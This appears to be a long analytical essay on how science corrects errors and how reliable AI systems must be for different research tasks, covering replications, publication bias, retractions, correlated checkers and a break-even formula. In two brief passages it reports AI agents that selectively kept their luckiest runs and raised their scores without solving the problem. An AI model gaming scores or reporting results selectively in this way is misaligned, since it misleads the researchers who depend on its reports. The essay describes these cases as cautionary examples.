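Studies differ on whether citations to a paper fall after a failed replication. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) found little change after 95 replications in psychology. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) covered 98 articles from much the same project and estimated a fall of 5 to 9 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication.

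In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) studied a larger sample of 228 papers that had all failed to replicate. They compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number its earlier trend predicted. Citations fell by 14 per cent on average, from about 24 a year to 21, and the effect grew with time. Other factors may have contributed, such as general criticism of psychology's older methods, but this is the best evidence that researchers take notice of failed replications.

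It is also evidence that discredited papers drop out slowly, since they keep 86 per cent of their citations. Wallrich and Röseler (2026) are now studying this in *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, using a library of over 1,000 replications and a matched group of other papers. This should help to separate the effect of a failed replication from general trends.

### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

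A field can accept a false claim without fraud if researchers mostly publish results that support it. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a series of experiments on a single claim. Researchers publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers revise their belief after each paper without allowing for the missing results. Once they are nearly certain that the claim is true or false, they accept it as fact or reject it, and the testing stops.

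Suppose an experiment wrongly supports a false claim 5 per cent of the time and wrongly contradicts a true one 40 per cent of the time. A positive result is then 12 times as likely if the claim is true (60 per cent against 5), so each positive paper multiplies readers' odds on the claim by 12. A negative result is 0.42 times as likely if the claim is true (40 per cent against 95), so each negative paper multiplies the odds by 0.42. It takes nearly three negative papers to cancel one positive paper.

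If the claim is false, 1,000 experiments will produce about 50 positive results and 950 negative ones. Readers would make up their minds long before the thousandth experiment, but the example is about the proportions.

| Negative results that researchers publish | Positive papers | Negative papers | Negative papers for each positive one | Belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 950 | 19 | falls |
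| 30% | 50 | 285 | 5.7 | falls |
| 10% | 50 | 95 | 1.9 | rises |

If researchers publish about 15 per cent of negative results, belief in a false claim neither rises nor falls on average. Some false claims can still become accepted by chance above that rate, and Nissen and colleagues estimate that preventing most of them from being accepted requires a rate of about 20 per cent. Real rates can be lower. They cite a survey of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials were published as negative. Another 5 negative trials were published with their results presented as positive.

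Demanding more evidence does not help when so many negative results are missing, because each additional paper is more likely to mislead readers. The problem gets worse if researchers try several analyses and report only the one that works. If the real rate of false positives is 25 per cent but readers believe it is 5, some false claims will become accepted facts even if researchers publish every result. AI agents can run many analyses and report selectively much faster than people can. Wen and colleagues' agents did something similar when they tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest.

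In the model, true claims almost always gain acceptance, which supports Mastroianni's view that the truth tends to survive. But false claims in the model tend to be rejected only if enough negative results reach readers.

The model cannot be used to estimate how many accepted facts are false. Real researchers often lose interest in a claim before reaching a verdict, and some readers allow for missing results. Nissen and colleagues say the model applies to modest facts that rest on one or two dozen studies, not to conclusions with a huge amount of evidence behind them, such as that smoking causes cancer.

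They also expect some errors to correct themselves. A negative result is more surprising, and so easier to publish, when most people believe the claim. In the model, this greatly reduces the number of false claims that become accepted. A false claim may also conflict with other findings until somebody has to re-examine it. Writing up a failed experiment takes time and brings researchers little credit. AI could help correct errors by making it easy to write up every failure, which would supply more negative results.

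### What retraction achieves

Journals had retracted more than 60,000 papers by the end of January 2025, according to *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025). A retraction is a much clearer warning than a failed replication, and most scientists seem to respond to it. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) describe an earlier study in which 240 of 250 retracted articles received fewer citations after retraction than in an equal period before it. In *Does Science Self-Correct?*, mattsclancy also argues that scientists quickly stop citing retracted work, and reports that even papers on similar topics lose citations.

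Science seems to correct errors better when they are in well-known papers. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compares retracted papers with matched ones and finds that highly cited papers lose more citations after retraction. This supports the strong-link view, because errors in highly cited papers are the most likely to do damage.

Other figures look worse, but they don't show that retraction had no effect. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* counted 6,327 citations after retraction, and about 30 per cent of the retracted articles that had any citations got more after retraction than before. A paper retracted within a year of publication has little time to collect citations before retraction and far more time afterwards.

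More seriously, people who still cite a retracted paper usually seem unaware of the retraction. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) reports Hsiao and Schneider's finding that, in biomedical articles, only 5.4 per cent of the passages citing a paper after its retraction mention the retraction. One reason is poor labelling. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* sampled 120 retracted papers and found that only 98 had a clear label on at least one public version.

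Nobody knows how many of these citations lead to further errors. A paper may mention a retracted study in its introduction without relying on it. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* traces citations of 39,449 retracted papers and defines harm as a shortfall in citations. That shortfall could mean scientists are sensibly avoiding doubtful work, so it is a poor measure of how far mistakes spread.

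Retraction also comes too late to prevent some of the damage, as Wakefield's paper showed. Software can now warn authors when their reference lists include retracted papers, although some authors have resisted the warnings. An AI system that checked every source for retractions before using it would be more careful than most of the people in Hsiao and Schneider's sample.

### When two checkers miss the same error

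Science can correct mistakes partly because different people make different ones. If two checkers each independently miss 10 per cent of errors, only 1 per cent of errors get past both.

Suppose that 5 per cent of all errors lie in a blind spot that the checkers share. Each checker misses all of these and about 5.3 per cent of the rest, so each still misses 10 per cent overall. Together they miss the whole blind spot and, by chance, another 0.3 per cent of all errors, for a total of about 5.3 per cent. Adding the second checker therefore cuts missed errors roughly in half, rather than to the tenth expected if the checkers missed errors independently.

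If each of n checkers misses a share m of errors, and a share b of errors lies in a blind spot common to all of them, then the share of errors that every checker misses is b + (m − b)^n/(1 − b)^(n − 1).

| Checkers | Errors that all miss, if independent | Errors that all miss, with a 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5% |

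Checkers added after the second catch almost no further errors. Testing each checker alone would not reveal this, because each misses 10 per cent whether or not they tend to miss the same errors. Someone has to test them on the same errors and count how often they fail together.

Elliot Kim and colleagues made this kind of comparison for more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models that chose at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This suggests that a second opinion from another company's model helps less than one might hope, although answering test questions is very different from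 checking a research paper.

Different models also tend to produce similar ideas. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models from four providers to generate hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the hypotheses were similar in meaning. They suspect that one cause is training models to give answers people prefer, which pulls them towards consensus. The experiment cannot rule out simpler causes, such as the models having been trained on the same literature. It also does not show that the models shared any mistakes, because some hypotheses may be common for good reason.

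Human reviewers also share blind spots, as the physicists who believed in the aether did. A second check is more useful if it works differently from the first, as OSVerify did when it found the error that twelve rounds of AI review had missed. A laboratory test or a Lean proof differs even more from a language model's opinion, so it is less likely to fail in the same cases.

### Fewer topics and fewer critics

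The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett have warned that AI could turn science into a monoculture, in which researchers favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools. In farming, a monoculture is a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. A scientific monoculture would be similarly vulnerable to a mistaken assumption that everybody shared and nobody was in a position to question.

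Hao and colleagues conducted the largest study of such narrowing, analysing 41.3 million research papers. As Bisht and colleagues report, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics scientists studied collectively and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

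The gains for individuals may partly reflect who chose to use AI, because productive scientists in well-funded fields may adopt new tools sooner. Fields with plenty of data also suit AI better and may have been growing anyway.

A 4.63 per cent fall in range is fairly small, and in a strong-link problem, more attempts could make up for it. If twenty attempts have an average score of 5 and a spread of 3, the best scores about 7.7 on average. If AI triples the number of attempts and reduces the spread by 4.63 per cent, the best scores about 7.8. If it reduces the spread from 3 to 2, the best of the sixty attempts scores only 6.9. In this example, tripling the attempts makes up for a narrowing of only about 6 per cent, because no score can lie outside the spread. Tripling would make up for more narrowing if a few results could score far above the rest. This is only an illustration, because the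 4.63 per cent figure measures the range of topics, not the spread of quality.

The fall in engagement may matter more for correcting errors. A scientist who tries to build on a colleague's wrong result has a good chance of discovering the error, and that happens less often if everyone works separately on similar problems.

### Invented references and recycled claims

Language models sometimes invent references, complete with a plausible title, authors and journal. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which only 7 per cent of the references in medical text from an early version of ChatGPT were fully accurate. In a 2026 audit of surgical information, about a third of the sources given by the worst models were invented or unverifiable. These figures are for chatbot answers, and the share of invented references in published papers is presumably much lower, because some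 authors check their references.

Checking references takes a lot of work. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers with 40 references each, and a reviewer needs two minutes to confirm that a reference exists. Confirming all 400,000 would take over 13,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Software could match most of them against a database, but the rest would take longer to check, because an unmatched reference might be an obscure book or a misspelt title, and it is harder to establish that a paper does not exist than to find one that does. If 5 per cent were unmatched and each took a person ten minutes, the conference would still need more than 3,300 hours.

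A citation to a real paper that does not support the claim is harder to catch than an invented reference, because someone has to read the paper, not just look it up. Chauhan cites a study in which language models' summaries overstated scientific claims in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The models were nearly five times as likely as human writers to broaden the original claim.

Unlike these measurements, Chauhan's main argument is a prediction. An AI system searches a literature in which positive results are over-represented, writes a confident paper, and has another AI system review it. Later systems find that paper and treat it as evidence. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that people's self-control runs out as they use it. A large multi-laboratory replication found little support for the theory, but a system that retrieved only the older papers could still propose it as a promising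 idea. An expert would easily catch one such proposal but could not keep up with thousands.

Chauhan measures the bias in a literature by her "null result gap", the share of claims that the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, she uses 92 per cent and 36 per cent, which gives a gap of 0.56. The 2026 replication project suggests a smaller gap of about 0.40 for the social and behavioural sciences, because about 90 per cent of the original results were significant and 49 per cent of the papers replicated.

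She then assumes that an AI system multiplies the bias by 1.4 when it searches, 1.3 when it writes and 1.2 when it reviews, which together multiply it by about 2.18. She chose these numbers with related research in mind but did not measure them in any working system. Multiplying 0.56 by 2.18 gives 1.22, which she calls an index because a share cannot exceed 1. The figure is not an estimate of the actual bias, but her argument does not depend on it, since favouring positive results at several stages would plausibly make the final bias worse.

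Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, warns that systematic errors could compound in AI systems that choose a hypothesis, test it, interpret the result and decide what to try next. He also fears that institutions will train fewer young scientists if AI can do their work more cheaply, and that in time too few people will be able to correct these systems. This worry is reasonable, but the evidence so far is mainly a comparison with what industrialisation did to craft skills.

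Real experiments should slow this build-up, because a system that has to make a material or grow a cell will sometimes get an unexpected result. If it reads only other systems' papers, it may never detect its errors. Bisht and colleagues doubt that current systems would respond well to such results. They cite simulated experiments in which language models could extend known results but consistently failed to detect anomalies that should have made them give up a hypothesis.

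### AI systems that find errors

AI systems can also remove errors from the scientific record. In mathematics, they have already exposed misstated theorems, mistakes in OpenAI's manuscripts, and Erdős problems wrongly listed as open.

An AI system can usefully search papers for errors, as it can search aircraft software for bugs, even if it raises many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 published papers contain a serious mistake. A system that catches 60 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound papers would flag 1,050 papers, 600 of them mistaken. Experts who checked the flagged papers, about a tenth of the literature, would find more than half of the papers with serious mistakes but miss the other 400.

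Someone still has to act on the warnings. The studies of failed replications suggest that many scientists keep citing a finding after its failure to replicate is public. AI could make the warnings easier to act on by alerting authors while they write, if databases recorded failed replications as well as retractions.

Whether errors build up depends on how many people and AI systems make and how fast they correct them. Suppose scientists publish 10,000 results a year, of which 10 per cent are wrong, and each year they correct 20 per cent of the errors still in the literature. The number of uncorrected errors settles at 5,000, because scientists then correct 1,000 errors a year, as many as they add. The table compares this with a world in which AI triples the number of results and halves the error rate.

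| | New errors a year | Corrections a year | Uncorrected errors in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 20% of those outstanding | 5,000 |
| With AI, correction unchanged | 1,500 | 20% of those outstanding | 7,500 |
| With AI, correction twice as fast | 1,500 | 40% of those outstanding | 3,750 |
| With AI, experts short of time | 1,500 | 1,000 at most | rise by at least 500 a year |

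In the second row, the literature contains more errors, but they make up a smaller share of it. A reader who looks up a single result is better off, because that result is more likely to be right. Someone who needs every relevant result to be right may be worse off if AI has also tripled the number of results they rely on.

Mathematics has a good chance of reaching the third row, because computers can check proofs as fast as AI systems write them in Lean. The fourth row is more likely in fields where only a new experiment can show that a result is wrong and few people have the time or money to run one.

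## How reliable an AI must be for different kinds of research

When correction is slow, a wrong result that passes its check can do harm for years. The amount of harm largely determines how reliable an AI system needs to be, but the cost of an attempt, the value of a success and the quality of the check also matter. The formula below combines all four. It is an unpublished simplification made for this comparison, but it shows why one scientist can use a system that is wrong 99 times in 100 while another should refuse one that is wrong half the time.

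### A break-even success rate

Suppose an attempt costs c, including the cost of checking it. With probability p the result is true, in which case it always passes the check and is worth V. A false result passes with probability f and then does harm H. The average gain from an attempt is pV − (1 − p)fH − c, which is positive when

p > (c + fH)/(V + fH).

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. One minus this rate is the error tolerance, the highest error rate at which the attempt is still worth making. In the table, a true result is worth $1,000 and an attempt costs $1.

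| False results that pass | Harm from each one that passes | Break-even success rate | Error tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | 0.11% | 99.89% |
| 1% | $100,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01% | $100,000 | 1.1% | 98.9% |

In the first row, fH is only 10 cents, so the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is slightly above one in a thousand. This is close to a pure strong-link problem. In the second row, one false acceptance cancels the value of a hundred true results, and the system has to be right about half the time. In the third row, the harm is the same but the check passes a hundredth as many false results, so a system that is nearly always wrong is again worth using.

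The third row assumes that the better check costs no more than the worse one. A system that is right 2 per cent of the time loses $961 per attempt with the worse check and gains about $9 with the better one. The better check is worth having only if it adds less than about $9 to the cost of each attempt. If the system were right 10 per cent of the time, that limit would be $90.

### A better model or a better check

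If a system is mostly wrong, improving the model does little to reduce harm. Doubling its success rate from 2 to 4 per cent reduces wrong results from 98 to 96 per cent, so false acceptances fall by only about 2 per cent, whereas halving f would halve them. Improving a system from 98 to 99 per cent right also halves false acceptances, and it produces a few more true results. If a false acceptance does little harm, a better check is hardly worthwhile. In the first row, for example, cutting f to 0.01 per cent would lower the break-even rate only from 0.11 to 0.10 per cent.

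A better model can also make an existing check less effective. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on short programming tasks with a fixed set of tests. Of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5 per cent passed, compared with 31 per cent of those from the much stronger GPT-4o. If the harm were $100,000, this difference would raise the break-even rate from 60 to 97 per cent. OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026) reports that Tao has noticed something similar in mathematics, where AI systems can produce polished arguments that hide the weak step.

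The stronger model may still be the better choice, because it produces fewer wrong programs. At those pass rates, if a weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and a strong one 90 per cent, 88 per cent of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97 per cent of the strong model's. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) also found that programs accepted from weaker models were more often wrong. All these models are now old, but anyone who replaces a model should measure the check again.

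Repeating a check is a less dependable way to improve it. Iyengar compared one AI judge's verdict with a majority vote of nine verdicts. On a set of mathematics problems, the vote accepted slightly more of the wrong answers (53 per cent, against 51 per cent for the single verdict), because the judges shared blind spots. On difficult science questions, the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than the single verdict did.

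A check can also test the wrong claim, as when a Lean proof establishes a misstated theorem. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes that researchers settle the list of claims before running any tool, so that nobody can quietly swap a claim for an easier one. A separate auditor then checks whether each test addresses the claim as stated. This takes far less work than building a new tool, although the auditor may be another AI system and can also make mistakes.

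### Where the formula fails

The formula applies to one attempt at a time. Using the same p for a long series of attempts assumes they are independent, which is often false when a system keeps trying the same problem. Iyengar reports that one small model succeeded in 27 per cent of its attempts at a set of 128 mathematics problems. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96 per cent of them. The model actually solved 61 per cent, because it almost never succeeded on 44 of the problems.

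Suppose a system solves half of all problems on 54 per cent of attempts and never solves the other half. Its first attempt at a new problem has a 27 per cent chance of success. But after five failures on the same problem, that problem is probably one it never solves, and the next attempt has only about a 1.1 per cent chance of success. That is well above the break-even rate in the first row of the table but no better than the rate in the third.

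Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on programming tasks. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty between 0 and 8, and treated computing as free. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, and with a high enough penalty, it was zero. By the formula, if 5 per cent of wrong programs are accepted and the penalty is 4, an attempt is worth making only on tasks where the model succeeds more than 17 per cent of the time. A few attempts are enough to solve the easy tasks, and most of the remaining tasks are probably below that level, which may be why the best number of attempts was so low.

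False results may also pass more often on hard problems, where people most want help. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that as problems got harder, an automatic check more often accepted solutions that human graders rejected. Someone who measures f on easy problems will therefore set the break-even rate too low.

A check may also reject true results. If it rejects half of them, the break-even rate in the first row of the table doubles to 0.22 per cent. In one of Iyengar's comparisons, an AI agent made a single attempt at each of several hundred software repairs, and a second AI system rejected any it rated as doubtful. The share of problems solved fell from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent because the second system rejected some correct repairs. A strict check is more useful when the system can try again.

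Harm is often the hardest number to estimate. Suppose a false acceptance usually does $10 of damage but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 million. The average harm is then about $100,000, so the system has to be right at least half the time. Someone who considered only the usual $10 of damage would accept a system that was right about once in 900 attempts.

The formula also adds up the value of every success, although in a pure strong-link problem only the best one counts. With the costs in the first row and a success rate of 2 per cent, the formula gives an expected gain of about $3,800 from 200 attempts. If all the attempts are at one theorem, a second correct proof is worth almost nothing, so the expected gain is about $760. Someone looking for the best of many results should take V to be the improvement over the best result so far. V shrinks as the search goes on, and the break-even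 rate rises.

### Five research tasks

We rarely know the right values for a real task, but we can often tell whether the resources spent on attempts or the expected harm from false acceptances matters more.

| Task | Main check | Cost of a false acceptance | What dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing conjectures | A search for counterexamples, then an attempt at a proof | Time spent on a false statement | Cost of examining each conjecture (c) |
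| Screening molecules | A laboratory test | More tests on a molecule that later fails | Cost of the laboratory test (c) |
| Literature search | Opening and reading the paper | A useless or misleading citation | Reading time (c), plus the harm from missed papers |
| Data analysis that others build on | Rerunning and reviewing the code | Wasted or mistaken later studies | Harm from false acceptances (fH) |
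| Assessing whether a system is safe | Expert judgement of indirect evidence | Injuries or deaths | Harm from false acceptances (fH) |

Research can tolerate the most AI errors in conjectures. A false one may waste a mathematician's week, but finding a counterexample can itself be useful. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) argues that ideas that are unlikely to be right still make research more efficient if their "verification leverage" is high, presumably meaning they are much easier to check than to invent. Suppose a correct conjecture is worth about $1,000. If a computer checks each conjecture for $1, about 0.1 per cent must be correct to break even. If a mathematician spends $100 worth of time on each, about 10 per cent must be. Tao is concerned with this cost of checking when he warns, in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*, that generating strategies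 without verifying them leads to a flood of untested ideas.

An automatic score can reduce the work of checking an AI's answers. The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI* describes a laboratory that wanted an equation for how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to the orientation of what the mouse sees. An AI system proposed a few hundred equations in 45 minutes for $8.25, or roughly three cents each, and a fixed program scored how well each fitted the data. The best-scoring equation was simple enough for the researchers to work out mathematically why it succeeded, which gave them a second check. But a system can also find ways to raise its score without solving the problem, as Wen and colleagues' agents did, so the article goes too far in claiming that such a system has no risk of hallucinating wrong answers if it can verify them.

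Screening molecules is similar, except that the check costs more. A false lead that passes the first test will usually fail a later one before any patient takes the drug. But whether a list of candidates is good enough depends on how it will be used. AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* reports that researchers examined 250 entries from an AI-generated collection of over 2.2 million supposedly new materials, and the collection turned out to be mostly junk. A laboratory that tests everything it intends to use might still find something valuable in it, but a scientist who treats it as a catalogue of real materials will be misled.

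In a literature search, a reader who tries to open each paper quickly finds the invented ones. The harm is greater when authors cite papers they have not opened. After the NeurIPS conference accepted papers with over 100 invented citations, its board said that incorrect references in 1.1 per cent of papers did not necessarily invalidate the papers' content. A comment from the University of Oxford called this a "who cares" attitude. The board is right about references that support nothing important, but it can identify those only by checking what each paper's argument relies on.

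Missing a paper can do more damage than inventing one, because nobody notices the omission. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes an effort to record AI search tools' findings about each problem on a website of open problems. Later searches treated those reports as authoritative, which made it harder for the tools to find anything new. If an early search missed a paper, later searches could therefore miss it too.

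Reviewers can limit missed papers by checking a sample of those the AI rejects. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) used AI to screen papers by title and abstract because its criteria were clear enough for a person to judge any decision. It notes that checking every decision would have lost most of the time saved. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen rejected papers and finds that none belonged in the review, the rule of three suggests that fewer than 1 per cent of all the rejected papers did.

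Data analysis needs a stricter standard when other people will build on it. AI as Normal Technology reports that leakage, an error in which a model effectively has access to the test answers in advance, has affected about 650 papers in 30 fields. Reviewers rarely look at code, so these errors easily get through. Rerunning the code is a better check, and although it takes time, it takes far less than repeating a medical trial.

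In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue that an untested idea does no damage while everyone treats it as provisional, but becomes a liability once a later claim or decision depends on it. They propose "decision gates", at which researchers must either check the claims that the next stage relies on or have a named person accept the risk. Suppose an analysis is right 90 per cent of the time, a quick review passes 20 per cent of wrong ones, and a careful review costs $100 more and passes only 2 per cent. If each later study that relies on a wrong analysis wastes $1,000, the careful review pays for itself, on average, once six studies depend on the result.

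Of the five kinds of research, safety assessment requires the most reliable AI. If wrongly declaring a system safe does $10 million of harm, a true result is worth $1,000 and the check passes 1 per cent of false results, the assessor has to be right 99 per cent of the time to break even. To bring the break-even rate back to 1.1 per cent, the check could pass only one false result in a million. Demonstrating that would require testing the check on about three million false results and having it reject them all. A correct assessment of an important drug is worth far more than $1,000, which lowers the break-even rate, but the share of false results that pass the check would still be difficult to measure.

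### How published guidance compares

Drug regulation comes closest to sorting research uses by the harm an error could do. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft with non-binding recommendations for AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Covington's *10 Practical Takeaways From FDA's Biopharma AI Guidance* (2025) explains that the draft does not apply to drug discovery. The FDA thus separates safety assessment from molecule screening, much as the formula does.

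The draft combines two factors, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* (2025). Decision consequence is how bad a wrong decision would be, which corresponds to H. Model influence is how much the AI's evidence counts relative to other evidence. It works somewhat like f, because a false result is less likely to cause a wrong decision if other evidence can contradict it. BioSpace's *FDA’s New AI Guidance Highlights Risks of Technology, Urges Early Sponsor Engagement* gives the FDA's example of a model that decides which trial participants can go home and which must stay in hospital for monitoring. Both factors are high, because the model alone makes the decision and a patient wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction without proper treatment.

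*HAIF* (2026), a general framework for teams of people and AI systems, also considers how easily people can check the output and how well the AI has done on that kind of task before. It is stricter than the formula when work is hard to check, and allows the AI only the lowest level of autonomy even if an error would do little harm. Under the formula, the break-even rate would still be only 1.1 per cent with the values in the first row of the table and no check. *HAIF*'s caution makes more sense over time, because it grants more autonomy only to a system with a good record, and nobody can establish a record on work they cannot check.

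Other guidance depends mainly on whether the AI's work can be checked. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that people can delegate mathematical proofs without trusting the system, whereas open-ended research needs either a trusted system or expensive oversight. Klowden and Tao consider AI relatively safe for reviewing human work, but unsafe for producing work that human reviewers and tools such as Lean cannot verify. Neither rule distinguishes an unverified conjecture from an unverified safety assessment, although the safety assessment could do far more harm.

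*Ascertaining Learning* (2026) objects that AI is most useful for tasks where checking has no clear limit and takes as much skill as doing the work. If so, c includes most of the cost of having an expert do the task, and AI saves little. That may be true of choosing a model for an unfamiliar problem, but less so of research-level proofs, which the paper also mentions, because Lean can check many proofs that no one has time to read.

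*Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) sorts social science tasks by whether someone can write down rules for them or whether they need unstated judgement. It recommends delegating literature synthesis and running analyses to AI, but not generating theories. If tasks are instead sorted by how much harm errors do, proposing theories looks safer than running an analysis that others will rely on, because researchers can discard a bad proposal. The two approaches conflict less if generating a theory includes deciding which one to believe. An AI system can suggest a hundred theories at little risk, but in a field with few decisive tests, choosing among them takes the kind of judgement that the paper recommends leaving to people.
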